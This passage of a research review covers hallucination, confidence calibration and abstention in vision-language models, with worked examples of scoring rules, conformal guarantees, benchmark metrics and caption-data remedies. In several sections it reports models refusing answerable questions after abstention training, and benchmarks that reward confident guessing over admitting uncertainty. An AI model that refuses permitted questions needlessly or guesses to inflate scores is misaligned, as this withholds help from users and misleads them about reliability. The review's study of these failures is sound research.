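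This pattern suggests that the method mostly made the model more cautious. With the added penalty, the model earns the most reward by stating a confidence below its true probability of being right. If both parts of the penalty have a weight of 1, the best stated confidence for an answer with a 50% chance of being right is 40%. This reduces overconfidence on unfamiliar questions without improving the model's ability to tell which answers are wrong. The newer Qwen3-8B did improve slightly on both measures, with ECE falling from 0.22 to 0.17 and AUROC rising from 0.66 to 0.69.

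Experiments on text models offer one explanation for why calibration transfers poorly. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training turned most confident errors into low-confidence ones, apparently by drawing on a signal the model already had. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what that signal might be by training 10 open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The predictions followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions they followed how strongly the model favoured a single option, whether or not it was correct. A model that consistently chose the same wrong option would therefore predict that it would be right.

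A model that always calls the black banana yellow could keep its high confidence for the same reason. Repeated sampling also misses errors that a model makes every time, so combining it with trained confidence may add little for errors that come from a language prior. However, Yax and colleagues did not let their models reason before answering, and they read the prediction from a probe instead of a written number.

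There are few multimodal tests outside mathematics. On MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, VL-Calibration gave the 4B model an ECE of 0.335, barely better than the best competing method's 0.340. The improvement was larger for the 8B model, with an ECE of 0.220 against 0.357.

### Training targets that tie confidence to evidence

Yang and colleagues call for a training method that rewards confidence for depending on the trajectory, but they do not propose one. TGS-pair could serve as the target, with more reward when the model's confidence differs more between sound and flawed text. However, the model might learn to recognise the style of the inserted errors. A fair test would be to train it on some kinds of error, such as wrong counts, and test it on others, such as wrong positions.

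*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that in an overconfident model, the updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration, so it applies one reward to the reasoning tokens and a separate one to the confidence tokens. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes training a differentiable readout of the model's confidence instead of having the model write a number. Both methods could make training more efficient, but neither by itself makes the model's confidence depend on the image.

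A simpler option is to keep the RLCR reward and vary the evidence, as Damani and colleagues did with text by removing paragraphs from HotpotQA. With images, a developer could train on each question with the full image, with the relevant region blurred or covered, and with no image. The developer would not have to choose how far confidence should fall. If covering a house number cut accuracy from 90% to 10%, the reward would favour the same drop in confidence. If the question could be answered from its wording, the reward would favour no drop.

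The evaluation should also control for question difficulty. A researcher could collect 20 attempts at each question, keep the questions with both right and wrong attempts, and calculate AUROC separately for each. A model that had learned only how hard each kind of question is would score about 0.5. A higher score would show that its confidence reflects something about the particular attempt, which ECE cannot show.

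## When should a model decline to answer?

A model should decline when an answer is likely to do more harm than good, which depends on the answer's chance of being right and the harm a mistake would cause. Researchers call declining, or saying "I don't know", abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models abstain too rarely because pre-training leaves gaps in their knowledge and the tests that developers use afterwards reward them for filling those gaps with guesses.

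### Why true training data still leads to errors

Even if every statement in the training text is true, pre-training teaches a model to imitate that text, including how often people state a birthday instead of admitting that they don't know it. Some people's birthdays never appear in the text, and no pattern predicts them, so the model can only guess.

Facts that appear exactly once in the training text give an estimate of how many are missing from it. Suppose the text has ten statements about birthdays: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two obscure people. The two single mentions make up 20% of the statements. Alan Turing devised an estimator that takes this share as the chance that the next birthday statement will be about someone new. A model that states birthdays as often as they appear in the text would therefore invent about 20% of them. It may have memorised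 the two birthdays it saw once, and the errors fall mainly on those it never saw.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an early version of this limit, and the 2025 paper extends it to questions and to models that can abstain. Let N be the number of training examples, s the share of them that concern facts seen once, and m the number of possible wrong answers to each question. With 99% probability, the error rate is at least

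s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − d.

The last term, d, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model assigns to its fairly likely responses with how often they appear in the training text. For birthdays, m is 364, so if s is 20% and N is 100 million, the limit is 18% minus d. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 90%, which makes the limit negative and therefore uninformative.

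Ordinary pre-training pushes d towards zero, but later training need not keep it there. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors and has a large d. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pre-training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the paper, likewise says that some questions are unanswerable for any model, but that a model can decline to answer them.

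The proof also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. A model that uses only the previous two words cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If both are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time. A vision-language model has the same problem when its encoder produces identical vectors for two different house numbers. The model could avoid the error by abstaining, but more text about house numbers would not help.

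### Scoring that rewards guesses

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so even a wild guess scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, the model that guesses scores higher, 64 to 60, despite giving 36 false answers.

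Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and stating the following rule in the prompt:

- A right answer earns 1 point.
- "I don't know" earns 0.
- A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only if p > t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula). An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The cautious model in the example would keep its 60 points, and the guessing model would drop to 64 − 36 × 3 = −44.

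Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the rule added to well-known benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence when many others reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring rule, so their paper does not show how much hallucination the old scoring causes. Experiments by Damani and colleagues support the general idea, since a reward that penalised confident errors made a model's confidence much more accurate on familiar questions. The rule also fits short answers better than long ones. A description of a photograph may contain twelve claims, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that counting the whole response as one error ignores how many of them are false. A model can also give a less precise answer that is still useful, such as "the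 late 1980s" for the completion of the Louvre pyramid, which is better than a wrong year or a refusal.

Then there is the choice of threshold. Ideally it would reflect the harm a mistake does, but that varies with the task and the user, so Kalai and colleagues accept somewhat arbitrary values as long as the prompt states them. The rule also treats abstention as free. Suppose a right reading of a scan is worth 1, a wrong one costs 9, and referring the scan to a radiologist costs 1. Answering is better than referring when

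p − 9 × (1 − p) > −1,

or when p is above 80%. If the referral cost nothing, the threshold would be 90%.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open text models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it or left it unchanged. The models responded to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold, so a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model bases its abstentions on its chance of being right.

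Stronger models do somewhat better. Moon describes a later case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that always abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's decisions to abstain depended far more on its calibrated confidence than on the difficulty of the question, and that the change from abstaining to answering was gradual. GPT-4o seems to use its confidence to decide whether to answer, but that is a weaker ability than applying whatever threshold the prompt sets.

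Moon also trained one of the small models, OLMo 3 7B, to abstain according to the stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training, the model answered about 1% of the questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to over 93%. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which at 0.75 scored higher than it would have by always abstaining.

### Trading answers for accuracy

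A developer can apply the threshold outside the model instead of relying on the model to follow instructions. In this method, called selective answering, a program collects the model's answer, estimates the probability that it is right, and shows it only if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

Moon tried it with the same 12 models. After each answer, the model judged in a fresh chat whether the answer was correct. Moon then used questions with known answers to convert the probability of that verdict into a chance of being right. The table gives averages across the models. The first row and the last two columns are approximate and calculated from Moon's figures.

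| Threshold | Share answered | Error rate among answers | Right answers per 1,000 questions | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 53% | 470 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 29% | 330 | 130 |
| 0.75 | 17% | 18% | 140 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 11% | 36 | 4 |

A threshold of 0.5 removes 400 wrong answers and 140 right ones. Raising it to 0.75 removes another 100 wrong answers and another 190 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a right one does good. A perfect estimate of correctness would have removed all the wrong answers and kept all 470 right ones. An estimator that ranks answers better lets the developer remove wrong answers while losing fewer right ones.

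These figures somewhat overstate performance, because the questions used for the conversion came from the same two collections as the test questions. When Moon set the conversion on one collection, TriviaQA, and applied it to the other, PopQA, the models answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than if they had abstained on every question.

### What conformal methods guarantee

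Conformal methods also use questions with known answers to set a cut-off, but with a mathematical guarantee. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the basic version, conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one.

Suppose a model gives a probability to each possible name for a plant in a photograph. The developer takes 99 photographs of known plants and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right name. To include the right name at least 90% of the time, the developer uses the 90th smallest score as the cutoff, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the system returns every name with a probability of at least 0.15 for each new photograph. If it returns only one name, that name can serve as the answer. If it returns several, the system can abstain or ask for another picture.

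The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model will produce large sets and so abstain often. But the guarantee applies to the sets, not to the answers the user sees. Suppose the model produces a single name for 50 of 100 photographs and gets 8 of them wrong. For the other 50 it produces longer lists, 2 of which omit the right name. The sets contain the right name 90% of the time, as guaranteed, but 16% of the single answers are wrong.

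Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, can limit wrong answers directly. With 999 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the developer chooses the lowest confidence threshold at which the system gives at most 49 wrong answers, because (49 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 5%. The system then has at most a 5% chance of answering the next question wrongly. The 5% is a share of all questions, including the refused ones, so if the system answers only 10% of questions, half of its answers could be wrong.

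Both guarantees assume the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same source and their order carries no information. A hospital that calibrates on sharp scans has no guarantee for blurred ones or for a new scanner. The guarantees also hold only on average. If 80% of the photographs show common plants and 20% show rare ones, 90% overall could mean 98% for common plants and 58% for rare ones.

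### A hallucination rate of 57%

The choice of denominator matters just as much in published scores. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a text-only test of hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. Two of the measures are

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

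hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained).

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. A model that always abstained would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested.

In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The gap between the two implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The hallucination rate is calculated over only the 21% of questions that it did not get right, so its rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

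About 87% of Fable's answers marked right or wrong were right, so its 57% hallucination rate does not mean that most of its answers are false. The rate can rise as a model improves. A model that gets 40% of the questions right and 12% wrong and abstains on 48% would have a hallucination rate of 12/60 = 20%. If it then learned the answers to most of the questions it used to decline, reaching 79% accuracy with no new errors, its rate would rise to 12/21 = 57%.

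A low rate may reflect caution more than knowledge, since a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

The net score is a better summary, but how it ranks models depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a cautious model answers 40% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4%, which means it answers 2.4% of all the questions wrongly. Its net score is 38, far below Fable's 67. If each wrong answer subtracted 9 points, as it would at a threshold of 0.9, the cautious model would score 18 and Fable −29. Fable might abstain more if the prompt stated the higher penalty, so a fair comparison requires running both models again with that penalty in the prompt.

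### Questions a picture cannot answer

Some questions can't be answered from the image, however capable the model. For *Certainly Uncertain*, Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024) created about 178,000 questions, roughly half of them unanswerable. For some, they used software to erase an object from a photograph and fill in the background, then asked about the missing object. For the rest, they had GPT-4 write one answerable and one unanswerable question from each detailed caption. These unanswerable questions require outside knowledge or concern the future, for example, or are too complex or ambiguous to have one answer.

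GPT-4V was right on 71.7% of a small sample, where abstaining counted as right for the unanswerable questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 47.5% on the full test, slightly below the roughly 50% it would have scored by always abstaining.

Chandu and colleagues then compared two remedies on another open model, Qwen-VL-Chat. Having the model abstain whenever its confidence was below a threshold raised accuracy from 63.9% to 66.9%. Fine-tuning the model on their data raised it to 78.6%, partly because the training and test questions came from the same process.

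Training a model to abstain can also make it worse at ordinary questions. The table compares three versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. UNK-VQA mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, the TDIUC questions are about objects missing from the picture, and VQAv2 is a standard test of visual question answering.

| Training data | UNK-VQA | TDIUC | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 36.6 | 47.4 | 76.9 |
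| Abstention data only | 47.7 | 95.4 | 50.0 |
| Both | 49.1 | 98.7 | 77.4 |

Training on the abstention data alone lowered the VQAv2 score by 27 points. It is unclear from the score how much of the drop came from refusing questions the model could have answered and how much from forgetting other skills. Mixing in the ordinary instructions removed the loss.

The labels are a weaker part of the study. One of the researchers checked about 6,000 test questions made with edited images and found around 1,200 invalid, for instance because the question was still answerable. The team removed these from the test but did not check the training data in the same way. A model trained on such examples learns to refuse some questions it should answer. Abstaining may also be the wrong goal for questions about outside knowledge, since a system with a search tool could look up some of the answers.

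Chandu and colleagues suggest using their measure, confidence-weighted accuracy, as a training reward. It adds the model's confidence when an answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong. Like the similar reward that Du and colleagues used, it encourages overconfidence, so the RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues would be a safer choice.

### Poor images and missing tests

Whether a model should answer a question about a degraded image depends on what the damage has hidden. A blurred X-ray may still show a broken arm clearly while hiding a hairline fracture. Declining to answer below a confidence threshold works only if confidence falls when the relevant detail disappears. But the *MedQ-Deg* benchmark found that models became more overconfident as medical images got worse. A threshold set on clear scans would then let through too many wrong answers on poor ones. This finding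 about confidence doesn't show how many scans a model would refuse, or how many of those a radiologist could still read.

Refusal rates on everyday photographs also do not show whether the refused questions were unanswerable. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Gemma 4 12B refused far more questions about poor-quality images than about clean ones, but some of the questions it refused may have been answerable.

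Chandu and colleagues propose labelling each unanswerable question with the reason for abstaining, and adding questions about the properties of objects that are not in the picture. The reason matters because a user can retake a blurred photograph but cannot do anything about a question that depends on the future.

A natural next step is to test stated thresholds with images, since Moon tested only text models and AA-Omniscience has no pictures. Researchers could ask each question about a clear photograph, a damaged copy and a copy with the relevant object erased, at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. For medical scans, radiologists would first have to mark which questions remain answerable at each level of damage. Researchers could then count needless refusals separately from wrong answers, and set the threshold at one hospital and test it at another.

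## How do captions and instruction data cause or reduce hallucination?

Training data lead a model to hallucinate in two ways. Some examples mention things that the picture does not show, so the model learns to describe things that aren't there. Others are accurate, but their questions can always be answered from the picture, so the model never learns what to do when a question can't be. Developers can correct the first kind and supplement the second with unanswerable questions. Both remedies work best on the kinds of errors that the new data cover, and they often make responses less detailed or cause needless refusals.

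### How a false phrase becomes a habit

Much pre-training data comes from the web, where an image's caption is often its title or alt text (a short description in the page's code). Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example "a man fishing at sunset on a lake with his guide" in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*. A photograph can show two people in a boat, but it can hardly show that one of them is a guide.

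Instruction data can contain hallucinations when the model that writes them has no access to the images. GPT-4 generated LLaVA's widely used set of 158,000 examples from captions and object positions supplied as text. *HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li et al., 2023) reports that one description in this set mentions "a few traffic lights" where the photograph has none.

During training, the model receives the photograph and the description as far as "a few", and has to predict "traffic". The loss for that token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives "traffic", so raising p from 2% to 40% cuts the loss from 3.9 to 0.9. Since no pixels show a traffic light, the model can only base the prediction on the earlier words and on things that usually accompany traffic lights, such as a road or parked cars. Lowering the loss therefore makes "traffic lights" more likely for other pictures with roads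 and cars.

Using automatic detectors, Yu and colleagues estimated that 28% of the set's sentences mention an absent object, 36% contain a wrong relation and 34% contain a wrong attribute. Training MiniGPT-4 on this set instead of its own 3,500 examples raised its score on MME's perception questions from 616 to 860, but also raised the share of its sentences with hallucinations from about 24% to 35%.

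### Questions that always have an answer

Accurate examples can also teach a model to ignore the picture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* includes a proof that the best possible model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best model that uses it by exactly

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

The first term is the uncertainty (entropy) about the answer A given only the question Q, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the model also has the image V. Suppose the image determines every answer in a set of yes/no questions. If "yes" is right half the time, ignoring the image adds an average of 0.69 to the loss per question. If "yes" is right 95% of the time, it adds only 0.20, and if "yes" is always right, it adds nothing.

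*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) describes a way to select training data using a similar quantity. The method compares the model's loss on each example with the real image and with a heavily blurred copy, then trains selectively on examples where the real image lowers the loss.

### Adding questions about absent objects

*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced LRV-Instruction, an early attempt to fix the imbalance. GPT-4 wrote the set's 400,000 examples from detailed text descriptions of images. The set includes three kinds of question with a false premise. Some ask about an object that isn't in the image, such as a hot air balloon. Some give an object in the image the wrong attribute, such as the wrong colour for a woman's clothes. Others change a fact, such as a name or date.

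The mix of true-premise and false-premise questions in the training data also affected accuracy. A model trained only on true premises got almost every false-premise question wrong, while one trained only on false premises got 10% of the true-premise questions right. A model trained on an even mix got 92% of the true-premise questions and over 80% of the false-premise questions right. These scores were easier to reach because the test questions came from the same generating process as the training data.

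On POPE, training on LRV-Instruction raised the accuracy of the open model mPLUG-Owl from 52% to 86% when the absent objects it was asked about were random, but only from 60% to 65% when they were objects that usually appear with those in the picture. Judging from the accuracy and F1 figures for that harder version, the trained model still answered "yes" for roughly two thirds of the absent objects. LRV-Instruction was also larger and more varied than the LLaVA data it replaced, so the false premises in its instructions may not explain the whole gain.

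The remedial data also contained errors. Annotators who checked 500 examples found only 85% of GPT-4's answers acceptable. At that rate, about 60,000 of the 400,000 examples would train a model on unacceptable answers.

### Removing unsupported phrases

Yu and colleagues tried to clean the LLaVA data instead of adding to it. Their method, HalluciDoctor, has four steps:

1. A parser splits each description into objects, attributes and relations.
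2. ChatGPT writes a question about each one.
3. Three vision-language models answer the questions from the image.
4. If their answers agree too little with the description, ChatGPT removes the phrase.

This reduced the estimated share of sentences that mention an absent object from 28% to 8%, while the average description shrank only from 96 to 88 words. The estimates for relations and attributes are less independent, because the checker used an earlier version of a model that also helped remove the errors.

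Yu and colleagues then trained MiniGPT-4 on each dataset and asked it to describe 500 new images in detail. The table shows the percentage of its sentences with each kind of error.

| Training data | Invented object | Wrong relation | Wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA data | 35.0 | 34.8 | 26.3 |
| LRV-Instruction | 24.9 | 21.0 | 24.8 |
| LLaVA data with phrases removed | 19.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
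| The same, plus counterfactual images | 16.6 | 17.1 | 20.3 |

The first and third rows are the fairest comparison, because they have the same number of examples and captions of similar length. Invented objects fell by almost half, and the model's total MME score rose from 1,149 to 1,207. LRV-Instruction had a mixed effect. GPT-4 rated the resulting descriptions as less detailed, and wrong attributes rose from 10.1% to 13.6% when counted by item instead of by sentence.

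However, if all three checking models fail to detect a small sign in the background, their votes may remove a correct description of it. Removing phrases therefore suits errors that existing models can already recognise.

### Rewriting captions before pre-training

The best public comparison of pre-training captions comes from Zhang, Zeng and colleagues at Tencent. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter language model and image encoder on 20 million image–caption pairs from each of four sources. The first source was the original alt text. The second was Recap-DataComp-1B, a public set of machine-written captions; in a sample, only 30% were free of errors. An unmodified Qwen2-VL-7B wrote the third set. The fourth, Hunyuan-Recap, came from a Qwen2-VL-7B that they had trained on 43,000 manually reviewed captions and then preference-trained to avoid false details.

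The first two columns give the percentage of the new model's captions that GPT-4o judged error-free, before and after brief instruction tuning. The last column gives the model's average score on the other 14 tests after tuning, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Pre-training captions | Error-free, before tuning | Error-free, after tuning | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text | 68 | 39 | 58.8 |
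| Recap-DataComp-1B | 34 | 44 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 65 | 66 | 62.4 |
| Hunyuan-Recap | 74 | 72 | 62.8 |

Most of the gain on the other tests came from replacing alt text with Qwen's descriptions. The improved captions added only 0.4 points, but raised the share of error-free captions after tuning by 6 points. Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of false details, because the improved captions also contain more names and facts. The Recap-DataComp-1B images were also different.

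The alt-text model looked accurate before tuning, perhaps because it had learned to write short captions with few claims to get wrong. Tuning may have made it write longer captions, which exposed its errors.

Rewriting alt text can also erase knowledge. For example, a captioning model could replace the name "Louvre" with "a glass pyramid". On 1,197 images from 20 subject areas, the model trained on alt text named the landmark correctly 37% of the time, and the model trained on Recap-DataComp-1B did so 27% of the time. Hunyuan-Recap keeps a name from the title if it fits what the image shows, and the model trained on its captions reached 45%. On medical images, however, that model scored 34%, while the model trained on alt text scored 41%.

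More data helped with names but not with false details. Using all 100 million Hunyuan-Recap captions instead of 20 million raised the average on the 20 subject areas from 44% to 54%, but the share of error-free captions fell from 74% to 73%.

Other studies suggest that the harm from bad captions depends on the task. *FarSLIP* (2025) found errors in 12% of short machine-written captions for satellite and aerial images and 20% of long ones, most often in counts, but the errors did little harm to the matching of images with text. In *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), machine-written captions for social media videos greatly improved search but made video classification less accurate. The researchers suspected that repetitive wording caused the drop in accuracy and had another model rewrite the captions. Neither result shows how the captions would affect a model that writes descriptions.

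### Details the model cannot see

A model can learn to guess from even a careful human caption if the caption mentions details that the encoder loses, such as the number and type of vehicles in "three limousines".

*Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) adapts captions to the vision-language model that will learn from them. A language model turns each caption into questions, such as how many limousines there are, and the vision-language model answers each one several times. If more than 20% of its answers to a question are wrong, the method removes that detail or makes it more general, for example by changing "three limousines" to "vehicles".

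They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on human-written captions before and after this change. Human judges found that the share of false claims in its descriptions fell from 33% to 17%. But the share of reference details it mentioned also fell, from 48% to 32%, and its descriptions shrank from 109 words to 55. The judges saw descriptions of only 20 images per model.

Most of the improvement seems to come from shorter captions. In an automatic evaluation, false claims fell from 47.2% to 33.7% when the program removed details that the model could not recognize, and to 34.7% when it removed details at random. The targeted version kept slightly more true details (25.8% against 23.9%), so matching captions to what the model can recognize helped, but much less than the overall drop in false claims suggests. Results for another model, PaliGemma, also suggest that length matters. Its descriptions did not get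 shorter after training on adapted human captions, and false claims fell only from 20.4% to 18.3%.

Shortening captions is not always the best way to reduce hallucination. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) argues that training on short captions biases models towards stopping early, and reports that correcting this bias yields longer descriptions with mostly relevant extra text. However, *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) finds more hallucination in long captions than in short ones. Studies of caption detail should therefore compare false claims in captions of equal length and report how many true details each model gives.

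Rewriting also changes the style of the data. In preference-training experiments, *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that a model learned less well from examples that GPT had rewritten than from examples in the model's own style.

### Counterfactual pairs

The two examples in a counterfactual pair differ only in one thing, such as whether a car is present. Such pairs weaken the association between things that usually appear together, such as cars and roads.

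HalluciDoctor's last step does this by adding often-hallucinated objects to scenes where they rarely appear. For most scenes, its formula for choosing them simplifies to

score = m / n,

where n counts how often an object in the scene appears with the hallucinated object, and m counts how often it appears with that object's usual companion. Suppose the hallucinated object is a car and its usual companion is a road. If cows appear with roads 40 times and with cars 5 times, a scene with a cow scores 8. If sofas appear once with each, a scene with a sofa scores 1. The program therefore adds the car to the picture with the cow, which is unusual but plausible, and writes "There is also a car". This lowered MiniGPT-4's rate of invented objects from 19.6% to 16.6%, but it also increased the amount of data. Adding the same number of ordinary pictures would be the right control.

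Changing the question takes less work than changing the picture. *Grounded Visual Factualization* (2025) pairs a photograph of two apples with the question "Are there three apples in the image?" and trains the model to correct the number. The model learns to resist a false premise, but because the image never changes, it does not have to respond to a change in the visual evidence.

Recent models still struggle with such changes. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), they often gave the usual answer when asked about an altered image. In several subject areas, they often did so even when the original was shown beside it.

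*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies the camera position in computer-generated rooms. In some views, the smaller of two objects looks larger because it is closer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged by appearance in 66% of these cases and answered correctly in 4%. Fine-tuning on such scenes almost eliminated answers based on appearance, but mostly by training the model to decline. It then declined 86% of the questions and answered only 14% correctly. Many of those refusals may have been unnecessary, since a single view can contain enough clues to recover the true sizes.

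### Examples where the right answer is to decline

The same study made questions unanswerable by hiding objects behind furniture. GPT-5.4 recognised only 21% of these questions as unanswerable, about the same as random guessing (23%), and Gemini 3 Flash recognised 51%. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found mirage rates of 57–75% across 14 vision-language models.

The most informative ablation is in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different kinds of examples and kept every other setting the same. The first three columns of numbers show the percentage of mirages for each kind of invalid image, and the last shows needless refusals on valid ones.

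| Training examples | Blank | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72 | 37 | 25 | 2 |
| Valid images only | 100 | 94 | 96 | 0 |
| Valid and blank | 0 | 92 | 92 | 0 |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 22 | 15 | 2 | 26 |
| All four kinds | 0 | 17 | 1 | 22 |
| Valid images with unanswerable questions | 91 | 72 | 69 | 0 |
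| LRV-Instruction | 82 | 73 | 66 | 1 |

Training only on valid images made the model answer almost everything, but its accuracy on valid images rose from 49% to 56%, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have seen an improvement. The model may have started answering almost everything partly because it learned to answer briefly, since telling the original model to answer directly raised its overall mirage rate from 45% to 90%.

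Training on one kind of invalid image sometimes helped with another. Training on wrong images cut mirages on blank ones to 22%, and training on wrong images from the same field taught the model to decline most wrong images from other fields. But training on blank images did not help with wrong ones, and LRV-Instruction's false premises did not teach the model to notice invalid images. Training on all four kinds, after a stage that trains the connector, barely changed accuracy on HallusionBench (56.2% before, 56.7% after). On MMStar, a test with different questions, the same training cut mirages on invalid images from 38% to 5% without lowering accuracy.

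The training also causes needless refusals, and their frequency varies from one run to the next. After one run, InternVL3-8B had a mirage rate of 14% and a needless refusal rate of 6%. After another, its mirage rate was 3%, but it refused 44% of the valid images and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. A trained Qwen model also refused more often when valid images were blurred, up to 75% of the time, though some of those questions may still have been answerable.

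A separate program, or detector, can check whether the image fits the question, without retraining the model. It can only withhold answers, though, while training can also improve them. Miah and colleagues report that such a detector reduced mirages to 7.5%. In the comparison for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a similar detector matched the trained model's mirage rate of 6% with slightly fewer needless refusals, but the model answered 38% of valid questions correctly with the detector, compared with 45% after training.

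Blank pictures are easy to spot, and *VisionTrap* (2025) criticises many earlier sets of unanswerable questions for being too simple. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) uses more natural cases, such as objects cut off by the edge of the frame and text too blurred to read. Its external training data combine 1,703 answerable questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, with 1,703 unanswerable questions from VizWiz about photographs taken by blind people. Because the two sources look different, a model might learn to refuse questions about any poorly framed phone picture. Adding an equal number of answerable VizWiz questions would guard against this.

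### Experiments on pre-training data

No public study shows how a given rate of false captions in pre-training affects hallucination in a large model. Such a study could copy the design of *Moving Alphabet* (2026), although that paper concerns models that generate video. It corrupted captions by controlled amounts and found lasting damage to the videos. Making the model follow its prompt more closely restored properties such as direction and size, but not image quality.

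Researchers could train models that describe images on verified captions in which 0%, 5%, 20% or 50% of the details have been replaced with false ones. They would keep the images, caption length and number of details the same. One version would use random errors and another would use plausible ones, such as mentioning a car when the road is empty, because plausible errors may be harder to unlearn. Every model would then receive the same instruction tuning on accurate data, to show whether later training corrects the effects of the false captions.

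Tencent's run on 100 million pairs took 15,360 GPU hours. If GPU time is proportional to the amount of data, a run on 20 million pairs would take about 3,000 hours, and 16 runs about 49,000. Repeating the extreme conditions with 100 million pairs and a larger model would show whether scale reduces the harm or makes the model learn the false associations more thoroughly.

A second experiment could vary detail and accuracy separately, using short and long captions, each in a true and a partly false version. A third could add blank, wrong and partly hidden images during pre-training instead of afterwards. If the model then declined the questions it should and needlessly refused fewer others, the current needless refusals would be partly due to developers introducing such examples late.

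## What do preference training and reinforcement learning change?

Preference training has cut the share of captions with invented objects from about half to less than a tenth in small open models, but other kinds of error have fallen much less. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers improves reasoning about images, but the reward depends only on the final answer, so it can reinforce a false description that happens to lead to the right answer.

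### One pair of captions

Most preference training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced for text models in 2023. Each training example has an image, a question, a preferred response w and a rejected response l. The loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(w) / p₀(w)) − log(p(l) / p₀(l)) ] ),

where p is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made beforehand. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may move from the copy. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

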